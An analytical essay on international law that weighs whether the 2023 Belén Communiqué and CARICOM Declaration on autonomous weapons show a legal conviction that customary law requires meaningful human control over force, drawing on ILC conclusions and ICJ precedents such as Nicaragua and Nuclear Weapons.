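# The Belén Communiqué and the CARICOM Declaration on autonomous weapons as evidence of customary international law

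## What the two documents say and which states adopted them

Two overlapping groups of Latin American and Caribbean states adopted the Belén Communiqué and the CARICOM Declaration on Autonomous Weapons Systems in 2023. In both, the states insist on meaningful human control over the use of force and call for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Lawyers could take the texts as evidence that these states believe international law already requires such control, or only as evidence that they want it to. The difference matters because a practice can become binding law without a treaty if enough states follow it and believe the law requires it.

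An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Governments have never agreed on a definition, as they acknowledged in their replies for the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a report by the Secretary-General. A description very close to this one did have wide support at talks in Geneva in May 2023, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2023). (The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body most closely associated with the laws of war.)

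Meaningful human control is the standard that people must keep real control over when, where and against what force is used. No treaty defines it yet. In their replies to the United Nations, states suggested it might involve having enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and being able to limit its targets, area and duration and to switch it off. The report on these replies also records the objection that no single standard could suit every such weapon.

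Customary international law is unwritten law that binds states because they generally follow a practice and accept it as law. Its two elements are state practice, which is what states do and, in some cases, what they say, and *opinio juris*, which is their acceptance that the law requires or permits the practice. In 2018 the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, set out how to identify both. Custom already covers autonomous weapons in a general way, and states named it to the Secretary-General among the bodies of law that apply to these weapons. The two documents might help show whether custom also contains a specific rule on human control.

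### The Belén Communiqué

The Communiqué came out of impatience with the talks in Geneva, where the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. The parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal that all the others accept. In Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch described the talks as deadlocked and said that a few military powers, notably Russia, had blocked any move to negotiations since 2021.

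Costa Rica's government instead took the subject to its own region, holding a conference with FUNPADEM, a local foundation for peace and democracy, on 23–24 February 2023 in Belén, near San José. It was the first meeting of governments from a single region on these weapons. Thirteen states from elsewhere sent observers, including the United States and Russia, and the UN's disarmament chief and the president of the ICRC spoke in favour of a treaty. By contrast, a week earlier the United States had proposed a declaration of non-binding guidelines on military AI, and the Netherlands had issued a "call to action" that, as Docherty and Wareham complained, also left out new law.

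The text follows the usual format of a diplomatic communiqué, listing considerations and then what the participants agree to do. The Costa Rica News' *Costa Rica agrees on the need to regulate autonomous weapons* covers it almost clause by clause. The states begin with the premise that emerging technologies endanger peace and security and unsettle the role of humans in war. They add that judging the legal and ethical implications requires examining how autonomy affects human control.

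The next clause matters most for custom. In it the states call it "paramount to maintain meaningful human control", to prevent the further dehumanisation of war and to ensure individual accountability and state responsibility, which is a state's duty to answer for its breaches of international law. But the states cite no rule in the clause that makes control compulsory, and they place it among the considerations, before the commitments. The English wording also varies between sources, with Docherty and Wareham quoting "paramount" and The Costa Rica News "essential".

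In neighbouring clauses, the states refer to international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), human rights law, the UN Charter and the Martens Clause. The Martens Clause is named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, and versions of it recur in later treaties on the conduct of war. It provides that where no treaty covers a case, people remain protected by established custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. This makes it an obvious clause to invoke for weapons that no treaty mentions by name. Lawyers have long disagreed about how much more the clause does. Some read it as a reminder that custom still applies, while others give humanity and public conscience some legal force of their own.

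The preamble also calls on the international community to respond to the dangers by "developing and strengthening the international legal framework". Docherty and Wareham took this as an admission that existing law has limits. They are probably right about "developing", which in this setting usually means making new law. "Strengthening" is vaguer, since states can strengthen a rule they already have.

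In the Communiqué, the states then recall their part in the CCW talks and a draft protocol to that convention, which thirteen states, eight of them Latin American, proposed in July 2022. They also mention a joint statement at the UN General Assembly in October 2022 and the region's 2014 proclamation of itself as a zone of peace.

What they finally agreed to do comes under four heads:

- to work together for the "urgent negotiation of an international legally binding instrument" (diplomatic wording for a treaty, or a protocol to one) with prohibitions and regulations on autonomy in weapons;
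- to take an active part in developing common positions for those negotiations;
- to keep cooperating with international organisations, civil society and academics;
- to go on talking among themselves about recommendations they could promote in the CCW and elsewhere.

The first purpose they give for the treaty is to ensure compliance with international law, including humanitarian law. This presents new rules as a way to get states to obey existing ones, so a reader could emphasize either the need for new rules or the law that already exists. None of the four commitments requires a state to change its own weapons or how it uses them. Article 36, a British disarmament group that welcomed the result, called the text a "political foundation" in *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023) but conceded that it set no specific roadmap.

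### The CARICOM Declaration

The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) came to the subject through IMPACS, its agency for crime and security, which ran a workshop in Trinidad in July 2023 on joining the CCW. CaribMagPlus (2023) reported that the agency's director, Lieutenant Colonel Michael Jones, complained there that small island states were not represented in the discussions, so "our views are not considered".

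Two months later, on 5–6 September, IMPACS held a conference in Port of Spain on the human impacts of autonomous weapons. Its partners were the office of Trinidad and Tobago's Attorney General and two organisations that campaign for a treaty: Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups, and Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist movement. The opening speakers included Costa Rica's ambassador to the UN, Maritza Chan Valverde, who had helped to present the Communiqué in February. The ICRC's director for the Americas reminded delegates of the Communiqué, and of texts that the Organization of American States and two Central American bodies had produced since, and urged them to agree on a strong declaration. They adopted a declaration on 6 September. Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* (2023) reports that a series of consultations preceded the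 adoption.

The Caribbean wording on human control is the stronger of the two. The states resolved to "support the indispensability of meaningful human control over the use of force", and an indispensable condition cannot give way to another concern, as a paramount one in principle can. However, the states tie this principle directly to the negotiation, because the same sentence continues "and thereby encourage" the pursuit of a treaty.

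The CARICOM states were also more exact about what the treaty should contain. The states at Belén had asked for "prohibitions and regulations" without specifying which weapons should fall under each. UNA-UK's *33 states call for urgent negotiation of new international law* (2023), from a British association that supports the UN, inferred that they wanted to ban systems that target people, but the phrase doesn't support that inference. The CARICOM Declaration called for two prohibitions: one on "unpredictable or uncontrollable" systems "capable of using force without meaningful human control", and one on systems "designed or employed to apply force against persons". Regulations would cover other autonomous weapons.

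The two bans closely resemble those the ICRC had been urging governments to adopt. The literal wording of the ban on uncontrollable systems is narrower than the principle behind it. A weapon that behaves predictably and that its operators can restrain would not be banned, even if it fired without anyone deciding that it should, unless it fired at people.

Much of the Declaration concerns matters that had received little attention in the Geneva arms-control talks. The states want the treaty to address diversion, the leakage of weapons to criminals, armed groups and terrorists, and the effects on "law enforcement and border security". Richards (2023), in *Caribbean Moving Against "Killer Robots"*, linked these concerns to a surge in murders in Jamaica, the Bahamas, and Trinidad and Tobago. The states also warn of discrimination by race, nationality, religion, gender and other status. They ask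 richer partners for money and training so that they can follow the negotiations at all, and they anticipate national legislation. Trinidad and Tobago's Attorney General, Reginald Armour, told reporters that he would recommend such a law to his cabinet.

The Belén clause on control is about warfare, whereas the Caribbean one is about the use of force in general, which includes police operations and border patrols. Humanitarian law, which includes the Martens Clause, applies only in armed conflict, while human rights law governs ordinary policing. So even if both groups of states had an existing legal duty in mind, it may not have been the same one.

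The two groups of states also preferred different forums. The Belén states included the CCW alongside "other multilateral fora", while the Caribbean states encouraged work in the UN General Assembly and other inclusive bodies. In announcing the Declaration, CARICOM (2023) wrote that there was "no specific international law" on the use or development of these weapons. This statement appears in the press release, not the adopted text, but it comes from the organisation in whose name the states adopted the Declaration.

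### Which states adopted them

Sources disagree on how many states adopted the Belén Communiqué. UNA-UK, Article 36 and The Costa Rica News all give 33, while Docherty and Wareham wrote "over 30". The ICRC gave three different figures in 2023: "more than thirty" in a statement made less than two weeks after the conference (ICRC, 2023), 32 in its May statement, and 33 in a speech by its president that appears in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ICRC president calls for new binding international constraints*.

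A count of 33 would make the region unanimous, since Latin America and the Caribbean has 33 sovereign states. A New Zealand campaign group's press release, Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (2023), also opens with 33 but lists only 29 regional participants, omitting Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Docherty, who addressed the conference, wrote with Wareham that "nearly every country" in the region attended, which fits 29 better than 33. The higher figure may come from confusing the number of states in the region with the number of delegations, or the absent states may have sent word of their support. Until a list of adopting states is found, 29 is the figure backed by named participants, and 33 is an upper limit.

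The 29 states on the Belén list include eleven of the "14 Member States" of CARICOM for which Jamaica's ambassador spoke at the UN in October 2023 (Wallace (2023), in *First Committee General Debate*). CARICOM has fifteen full members, but one of them, Montserrat, is a British territory.

| | States |
|---|---|
| On the Belén list and in CARICOM (11) | Antigua and Barbuda, Bahamas, Barbados, Belize, Guyana, Haiti, Jamaica, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Suriname, Trinidad and Tobago |
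| On the Belén list, outside CARICOM (18) | Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras, Mexico, Panama, Paraguay, Peru, Uruguay, Venezuela |
| In CARICOM, not on the Belén list (3) | Dominica, Grenada, Saint Kitts and Nevis |
| Neither (1) | Nicaragua |

Another document helps to clarify Nicaragua's position. On 25 March 2023 the Ibero-American states, a group made up of Spain, Portugal, Andorra and the Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries of the Americas, issued a communication that repeats the four Belén commitments almost word for word. The United Nations lists Nicaragua among the states behind it, along with all eighteen in the second row of the table. A photograph in CARICOM's announcement shows Grenada's UN ambassador at the adoption of the Declaration in Port of Spain. For Dominica and for Saint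 Kitts and Nevis, the only evidence is their membership of CARICOM and the disputed total of 33.

Accounts differ on whether states signed the two documents or adopted them. Amnesty International's *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023) refers to a signing at Belén, and the Future of Life Institute's guide for diplomats (2024) uses the word "sign" for the CARICOM Declaration, but both are advocacy groups writing in shorthand. Accounts from closer to the events describe adoption instead. According to *Stop Killer Robots Global Meeting Showcases Campaign's Strength*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, participating states "adopted" the Communiqué at the end of the conference, and Richards writes that "conference delegates" adopted the Declaration. None of these accounts names a signatory. Most likely, the delegations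 present in both places agreed on a text and the hosts published it.

Most of those delegations were not of high political rank. The notice in Project Ploughshares' *Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) announced that "government experts" would attend. Peru sent a counsellor and a "Minister", according to Andina's *Peru participates in conference on social, humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons* (2023), though the second title is probably a diplomatic grade, not a cabinet post. Costa Rica, the host, sent more senior people. In *ICRC president statement to the Regional Conference*, Spoljaric Egger (2023) greeted the country's First Vice President and a minister. The Communiqué gained political weight, if at all, a month later, when the Ibero-American summit of heads of state and government endorsed it, as the ICRC reported. That endorsement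 covered the Latin American states but none of the fourteen in CARICOM.

The ministers CARICOM named as attending in Port of Spain were all from Trinidad and Tobago: the Attorney General, the Minister of National Security and a minister in the Attorney General's office. Other members sent ambassadors or staff from their missions to the UN. Sanders, a Caribbean diplomat who spoke on the opening day, described his audience as "law enforcement officers, lawyers and diplomats".

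CARICOM's announcement did not list the delegations. Besides the host and Grenada, the reports identify Barbados and Belize from their statements. Belize was ready to support a regional declaration, while Barbados, as Richards records, worried about the loss of human control but also noted that the weapons could bring significant military advantage. It would therefore be rash to conclude that each of the fourteen governments considered and approved the text. According to Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024), CARICOM later submitted the Declaration to the UN Secretary-General in 2024 as its own view, and that submission ties the membership as a whole to the text. The Communiqué was submitted in the same round.

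At the time of the July 2023 workshop, only four CARICOM members were parties to the CCW, and Jones said that hardly any had attended its meetings on autonomous weapons since 2014 (CaribMagPlus). The CCW's records therefore contain little about the views of most Caribbean governments before 2023. This makes the two documents more important as evidence of these states' views than of the views of Argentina, Brazil or Costa Rica, which had been arguing their positions at the CCW's meetings in Geneva for years.

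## The case that the documents express a legal conviction

The groups that publicised the two documents described them in political terms. Article 36 called the Communiqué a political foundation, Stop Killer Robots wrote that the Declaration would contribute to the "political and policy landscape", and CARICOM described the Declaration as a step in advancing the region's position. None of them called either text *opinio juris*, and neither do the scholars who argue that existing law already implies human control. The case for reading the documents that way has to combine the general doctrine of custom with legal writing on human control.

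### How a conference text can count as evidence

In the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2019), a resolution passed in December 2018, states took note of the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions and commended them to anyone who has to identify a customary rule. This makes the conclusions hard to ignore, although they are not binding.

Conclusion 10 of the United Nations' *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) lists forms of evidence of *opinio juris*, including public statements on behalf of states and their conduct in connection with resolutions at intergovernmental conferences. According to the commentary, states can make such statements jointly. Conclusion 12 deals with the resolutions themselves. The Commission defined "resolution" to include any act that states adopt at such a conference,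 whatever they call it and whether or not it binds them. The Belén Communiqué and the CARICOM Declaration both fit this definition.

Under conclusion 6, words can also be state practice, and the commentary gives diplomatic protests as an example. This helps the argument, because a state that owns no autonomous weapons has little other practice to cite. The Commission counts abstention only when it is deliberate, and a state that never had the option of using such weapons has not deliberately abstained.

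An advocate could therefore use the same two documents as evidence of both elements of custom. The Commission allows this but requires a separate inquiry for each element. It considers statements more useful as evidence of legal conviction than as practice. The United Nations commentary describes a belief about the law without supporting practice as "mere aspiration".

Under these conclusions, the documents count as evidence but do not carry much weight. The clearest evidence of *opinio juris* would be an express statement that customary law requires human control, and the states made no such statement at either conference. The Commission also gives less weight to texts from gatherings with limited membership than to General Assembly resolutions, and it notes that resolutions generally get less legal review than treaties.

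### The Nicaragua judgment

The best precedent for drawing law from a non-binding text is *Nicaragua v. United States*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1986. Nicaragua had sued over American support for the Contra rebels and the mining of its harbours. The Court could not apply the UN Charter's ban on the use of force because of a United States reservation about multilateral treaties, so it had to ask whether customary law contained the same ban.

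The judges found *opinio juris* partly in the attitude of states towards General Assembly resolution 2625, the Friendly Relations Declaration, adopted without a vote in 1970. In it, states declared that every state has a duty not to threaten or use force against another's territory or independence. They also described its principles as basic principles of international law.

The Court held that consent to the resolution's text could be understood as "an acceptance of the validity of the rule" in its own right, not merely as a restatement of the Charter. The Commission later included the Court's sentence in its commentary on conclusion 12. The Court gave similar weight to United States support for a resolution condemning aggression, which the Sixth International Conference of American States passed in 1928. The Court has therefore already treated support for a resolution of a regional conference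 in the Americas as evidence of legal conviction.

By analogy, the governments that agreed to the Belén and CARICOM texts accepted the validity of a rule that humans must keep control over the use of force. But the analogy is loose. The Friendly Relations Declaration was drafted over years by a committee that the Assembly had set up to elaborate legal principles, and it uses the language of duty. The ban on force was also in a treaty, and both parties to the case accepted that it was customary. Even then, the Court said that *opinio juris* should be deduced from such resolutions only "with all due caution". The Belén and Port of Spain conferences lasted two days each, and no treaty contains a rule requiring human control. The precedent helps only if the states at these conferences were declaring a rule, which depends on what they meant by calling human control paramount or indispensable.

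### Control as a duty that existing law implies

The states at Belén placed the clause on human control among references to existing law. Richards reports that the Caribbean states also wanted new binding measures "to ensure compliance with international law". An advocate would argue that these states regard human control as necessary to meet duties they already have. Armed forces must spare civilians and governments must answer for violations, and neither is possible if no person controls the weapon. On this view, a treaty would spell out an obligation that already exists.

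The Commission left some room for this kind of reasoning. It insisted on evidence of practice and *opinio juris* for every customary rule, but its commentary permits cautious deduction where a possible rule operates against the background of more general customary rules. It might then be enough for an advocate to show that the customary rules on attacks already contain a rule on human control and that states recognise this, without proving a new, separate rule.

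The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, gives the fullest argument for such a duty under humanitarian law. It starts from Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, which places duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These people must judge whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and call off the attack if circumstances change. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. The ICRC concludes that the user must assess every possible strike in advance, which is feasible only with tight limits on the targets, the area and the duration. If the user cannot understand or predict what the weapon will do, using it is "tantamount to blind firing", and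 the existing customary ban on indiscriminate weapons applies.

The ICRC argues that the need for human judgement is implied by treaty provisions and by customary rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. It does not assert a separate customary rule of meaningful human control. It wants a treaty to "clarify, strengthen and build on" existing protections, which is close to the Belén Communiqué's phrase about "developing and strengthening" the legal framework. A state can therefore consistently believe that the law already requires human judgement and still ask for a treaty. But the ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about which limits follow from existing rules, and that those rules leave some questions unresolved.

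The ICRC paper also cites a statement that supports the argument better than the Belén clause does. In the October 2022 joint statement that the Communiqué recalls, seventy states told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that human beings must exert "appropriate control, judgment and involvement" over weapons to ensure compliance with humanitarian law. This ties control directly to binding law, though "appropriate" control may be less than "meaningful" control. Although the paper collects state support for human judgement, it cites the CARICOM Declaration only on the risk of proliferation, which is a telling omission.

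The ICRC set aside accountability, human rights law and the Martens Clause, all of which the states invoked at Belén. In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky, two Israeli professors of international law, discuss much of what the ICRC set aside. They assume for the sake of argument that an autonomous weapon could follow the rules on targeting better than soldiers do, and ask whether the law might still require human control.

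Their answer relies on the fact that humanitarian law permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them. A soldier may hold fire out of mercy or on a whim. A machine programmed to use all the force the law allows would remove that choice, and with it the victim's hope of being spared. The professors connect this freedom to the principle of humanity, which lawyers could use through the Martens Clause to fill a gap in the rules. They find more support in human rights law, where the right to life includes a right to live with dignity. The UN Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member, said that states should not develop or operate autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgement unless they had established that using them would respect the right to life. Because humanitarian law does not address human control, human rights law might govern this issue even on the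 battlefield.

Shany and Shereshevsky write only that a control requirement "may find some support" in the principles of humanitarian law, and they accept that a duty under human rights law is in doubt. They also concede that it is difficult to call autonomous weapons unlawful under existing law, and they would prefer new rules written for these weapons. They argue about what existing principles could be read to imply and do not claim that states have accepted a customary rule.

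The Belén clause on "individual accountability" can also be read as expressing a legal conviction. In a speech to the Belén conference, published as Docherty (2023) in *Expert Panel on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons*, Bonnie Docherty argued that human rights law guarantees individual accountability and that autonomous weapons leave a gap in it. The delegates who adopted the clause had therefore heard a legal argument for it. This makes the legal reading more plausible, although a speech by a campaigner is not evidence of what the governments believed.

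In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, the international relations scholar Ingvild Bode (2025) likewise finds "an implicit basis" for human control in the law on accountability. She describes the explicit commitments that states have made as a "soft legal norm", meaning a voluntary one, but one grounded in binding law. Her main subject, however, is a social norm, a largely unspoken sense of what conduct is appropriate. She examined air defence systems, which 89 states operate, and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving at a target and which at least fifteen militaries have in service. Human operators remain involved, but they often have only seconds to decide or cannot follow what the system is doing. Bode concludes that states have gradually come to accept this reduced control as good enough. She did not study the Latin American and Caribbean states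 in particular, but a customary rule needs general practice, and the practice she describes supports a much weaker standard than the one the two documents call for.

### Whether "paramount" means "legally required"

An obvious objection is that "paramount" expresses importance, not legal obligation. A government can call education or clean water paramount without implying that international law obliges it to provide them. The states at Belén did not write that they "must" or "shall" maintain control, or that they had a duty to do so. The Costa Rica News uses "essential", which is closer to necessity but could mean legal, moral or practical necessity.

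The Commission starts from a resolution's precise wording, but it also looks at references to international law and accepts that the preamble, as well as the operative part, may be significant. The Belén clause should therefore be read with the clauses around it, and its place among the considerations does not disqualify it as evidence of a legal conviction. "State responsibility" is also a legal term, and if control is necessary to ensure it, control serves a legal purpose.

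That reply shows that the states had law in mind, but not that they thought the law required this particular means. Many international obligations require a state to achieve a result but let it choose how, so a government could believe that human control is the best way to ensure accountability without believing that using another way would break the law. The same clause also gives the prevention of further "dehumanization of warfare" as a reason, which is at least as much a moral aim as a legal one. The Caribbean word "indispensability" partly answers the point about choice of means, because an indispensable means has no substitute. But the Caribbean states resolved to "support" that indispensability, and a state does not usually speak of supporting an obligation it is already under.

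The wording is therefore compatible with a legal conviction but does not express one. A reader can find *opinio juris* in it only by adding a premise that the states left out, that existing duties cannot be met in any other way. The ICRC comes close to stating that premise for armed conflict. Docherty and Wareham, who knew the Communiqué well, did not state it. They wrote in Just Security that humanitarian and human rights law "badly need an update", and they listed "interpretations of how existing law applies" among the voluntary measures that attract governments opposed to a treaty. Campaigners thus had a tactical reason to avoid the argument, since a government that says the law already requires human control can then argue that no treaty is needed.

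### The other regional texts of 2023

Repetition might make up for some of this vagueness. The International Court of Justice accepted in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that a series of resolutions can show *opinio juris* gradually taking shape, and the Belén Communiqué was soon followed by others. Orr (2023), in *Regulating autonomous weapons*, her speech for the ICRC in Port of Spain, named three from the same year:

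- a resolution of the General Assembly of the Organization of American States (OAS);
- a communiqué of the Central American Integration System (SICA), an organisation of governments;
- a resolution of the Central American Parliament (PARLACEN).

The Ibero-American summit's communication of March 2023 belongs with them. The rank of those who endorsed it helps the argument, because the Commission gives more weight to senior members of a government than to junior officials. But as far as is known, the summit repeated only the four commitments, which do not include the clause on human control. Its endorsement is therefore strong evidence that these governments wanted a treaty, but much weaker evidence that they thought the law already required human control.

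Orr praised the other three texts together for showing "commitment and leadership" on humanitarian, legal and ethical concerns, but she quoted none of them. Her praise shows that the subject had spread quickly through the region's institutions, but not that the OAS, SICA or PARLACEN repeated the language on human control. A text that only repeats the call for a treaty cannot add to the evidence that a rule already exists.

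Even if the PARLACEN, SICA and OAS texts did contain wording that treats human control as an existing obligation, they would not count equally as evidence of a legal conviction. PARLACEN is an assembly of parliamentarians, who do not speak for their governments in foreign affairs. SICA's members are governments, but nearly all of them had attended the Belén conference, so SICA's communiqué would mostly show the same states repeating themselves. The OAS resolution could matter more, because its members include the United States and Canada, neither of which adopted the Belén Communiqué. If those two states had accepted that wording, the conviction would extend beyond the states already campaigning for a treaty.

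## The case that the documents express a political aim

At both conferences the states asked for a treaty, which governments usually do when they think the law lacks a rule they want. On this reading, the two documents propose changing the law, and a lawyer who cites them as *opinio juris* confuses what the states want the law to be with what they believe it is. The International Law Commission wrote that evidence of *opinio juris* must reflect a state's views on "the current state of customary international law", so a government's opinion on what the law ought to become does not count.

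The United Nations commentary on conclusion 2 uses the phrase "mere aspiration" for beliefs unsupported by state practice, whether they concern what the law already is or what it ought to be. This weakens the legal reading, because even if every adopting government sincerely believed that custom requires human control, there would be no such rule unless states generally acted on it.

The wording at Belén also favours the political reading. The states wrote of "developing and strengthening" the legal framework when they could have written "codifying" or "confirming". The International Law Commission's 1947 statute distinguishes "progressive development", which means drafting treaties on matters that the law does not yet regulate or where practice is thin, from "codification", which means writing down rules that already have extensive practice behind them.

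The International Court of Justice relied on a similar clue in the *Asylum* case of 1950, between Colombia and Peru. Colombia claimed that under Latin American custom a state sheltering a fugitive could decide alone whether the offence was political, and it cited a convention signed at Montevideo in 1933. According to its preamble, that convention modified an earlier one, which the judges took as a sign that it did not merely codify existing custom.

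### How much CARICOM's announcement proves

The wording of CARICOM's remark that there was "no specific international law" on autonomous weapons probably came from campaigners, which weakens the remark as an admission that no rule exists. UNA-UK (2023) used the sentence word for word in its article on the Belén Communiqué, and Stop Killer Robots helped to organise the Port of Spain conference. The announcement lists IMPACS, the crime and security agency, as its media contact, and nothing in it suggests that a government's legal adviser approved the sentence.

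The remark is also narrower than it looks, because in the next sentence CARICOM questioned whether these weapons conform with "applicable" humanitarian, human rights and criminal law. That question makes sense only if those bodies of law already govern the weapons. Mary Wareham pointed out in Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Ethical Considerations to UNGA Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) that the Martens Clause applies when specific law is lacking.

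The remark still counts against the argument that customary law bans the use of autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Such a ban would be specific law on autonomous weapons, and an organisation whose members believed it existed would probably not have published the remark. The remark does not affect the ICRC's argument, which derives the need for human judgement from general rules on attacks.

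### Sorting the clauses

A clause in a diplomatic text can state existing law, express a judgement about policy, or promise action. The table sorts five clauses into these categories.

| Clause | Document | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian law, human rights law and the UN Charter are relevant | Belén | Existing law | The states treat this law as already in force, but do not derive a duty of human control from it |
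| It is "paramount to maintain meaningful human control" | Belén | Policy judgement | The states rank a goal and give reasons for it, without naming a duty |
| To "collaborate to promote the urgent negotiation" of a treaty | Belén | Promise to act | The commitment is to diplomacy |
| To "support the indispensability of meaningful human control" | CARICOM | Policy judgement and promise | The states endorse a principle and use it as a reason to seek a treaty |
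| To work for a treaty that "prohibits unpredictable or uncontrollable" systems | CARICOM | Promise to act | The prohibition would come from the future treaty |

Only one clause states existing law, and it concerns neither human control nor prohibitions. The last row is the strongest evidence against the legal reading. Customary law already forbids weapons that their users cannot direct at a military target, so the Caribbean states could have declared at least some uncontrollable systems unlawful without controversy, but they left the prohibition to the treaty.

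The Commission also considers what governments say just before or after they adopt a text. According to Richards, Trinidad and Tobago told the Port of Spain conference that meaningful human control was needed to protect civilians, and repeated its support for "new legally binding rules". Belize referred to "a fundamental duty to safeguard human rights", but concluded that CARICOM's members should help to start negotiations. Richards quotes neither government as claiming that the law already required human control.

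General Assembly resolution 96(I), of 11 December 1946, shows how states write when they mean to declare existing law. It affirmed that "genocide is a crime under international law", which states the present legal status of an act. The Commission cites this sentence as an example of declaratory language. An equivalent sentence in the Belén Communiqué or the CARICOM Declaration would have affirmed that using force without meaningful human control violates international law.

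In the same resolution, the Assembly asked for work to begin on a draft convention against genocide. States can therefore declare existing law and request a treaty in a single text. By contrast, the United Nations draft resolution of 2025 on autonomous weapons uses the word "required" to describe "a comprehensive and inclusive multilateral approach" to the problem, not any particular conduct in war.

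### The *Nuclear Weapons* opinion

In 1994 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The Court gave its advisory opinion in July 1996. The judges found no treaty that banned these weapons outright, so they looked for a ban in customary international law.

No state had used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Some governments argued that this restraint showed that states believed using the weapons was illegal. The nuclear powers replied that they had kept the weapons for deterrence, had always reserved the right to use them, and had not faced circumstances that justified doing so. The Court found states "profoundly divided" over what the restraint meant and could not find *opinio juris* in it.

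The judges then considered a long series of General Assembly resolutions. In the first, resolution 1653 (XVI) of 1961, the Assembly declared that using nuclear weapons violated the UN Charter and was a crime against mankind and civilisation. It passed by 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions. Several of the resolutions drew many negative votes and abstentions, and the judges considered them "a clear sign of deep concern" that fell short of establishing a legal conviction.

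The judges also noted that in 1961 the Assembly had relied on general rules of custom to declare nuclear weapons illegal. If a specific rule had existed, the Assembly could have cited it. Every year the Assembly asked states to conclude a convention banning the use of these weapons, which the Court took as evidence of a desire for a ban. The Court concluded that tension between a "nascent *opinio juris*" and the "still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence" was hampering the emergence of a customary prohibition. It held that neither custom nor treaty law contained a comprehensive and universal ban, by eleven votes to three.

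The Court still applied general law to nuclear weapons. It found that their use would generally violate humanitarian law but, on its president's casting vote, left open whether a state could lawfully use them to defend its survival.

Much of this reasoning applies to autonomous weapons. The states at Belén also cited general bodies of law instead of a specific rule on human control, and asked for a treaty. By the Court's logic, they knew of no specific rule and wanted one. In both cases, some major military powers oppose the proposed ban, and humanitarian law applies even without a specific rule.

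But the case for a customary rule on human control is weaker in two respects than the case against nuclear weapons that failed in 1996. The Assembly had expressly called the use of nuclear weapons illegal, but the states at Belén and Port of Spain did not say this of autonomous weapons. Opponents of nuclear weapons could also point to fifty years of non-use, while Docherty and Wareham wrote in Just Security that forces were already using weapons with autonomous functions in Ukraine and elsewhere.

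In other respects it is stronger. No state is known to have opposed either regional document, but this shows agreement only within the region, because the main opponents of a treaty took no part in adopting them. States are also less divided than they were over nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers rejected the alleged prohibition altogether, whereas governments at the CCW talks, including the main military powers, agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. One of these is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons (Blanchard and Goussac, *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). Responsibility is a weaker requirement than control, because a commander can be answerable for a weapon that nobody can redirect after launch, but the principle gives supporters and opponents of a treaty some common ground.

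### Why a call for a treaty does not prove a gap

The political reading assumes that states would not ask for a treaty on human control if the law already required it. Resolution 96(I) is a counterexample, since it affirmed that genocide was a crime under international law and also called for a convention on it. The ICRC likewise asks for new rules while holding that existing law restricts these weapons. States may want a treaty to make an existing rule more precise or easier to enforce. Under the International Law Commission's conclusion 11, a treaty can codify a customary rule or crystallise one that is still emerging.

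A treaty codifies custom when it sets down a rule that already binds states. To show this, a lawyer looks first for an express statement in the treaty, such as the one in the 1948 Genocide Convention, where the parties "confirm" that genocide is a crime under international law. If there is none, the drafting records may show that the negotiators thought the rule was already customary. If the treaty lets states opt out of a provision by reservation, that suggests the provision is not customary, though not conclusively. All of this is evidence only of *opinio juris*, and the lawyer must still find widespread, representative and consistent state practice. For a treaty rule requiring human control of weapons to codify custom, the negotiators would have to say that they were confirming an existing duty, and armed forces would have to be keeping such control already.

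In crystallisation, a rule is still emerging when treaty negotiations begin. The treaty gives the rule a settled form, and states' practice and legal convictions then consolidate around it. One example is the exclusive economic zone, in which a coastal state controls fishing and other resources up to 200 nautical miles from shore. In 1985 the International Court of Justice called it "incontestable" that the zone had become part of customary law, although the 1982 convention setting out its rules was not yet in force.

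The Court was stricter in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969. It refused to find that a 1958 convention had crystallised a rule for dividing the seabed, because the International Law Commission had proposed the rule "with considerable hesitation" and partly as an experiment. A rule on human control would therefore need some earlier practice, an agreed formula, and evidence that states followed the formula because they thought custom required it. The conduct of states outside the treaty would be especially useful evidence, since the parties might only be honouring it.

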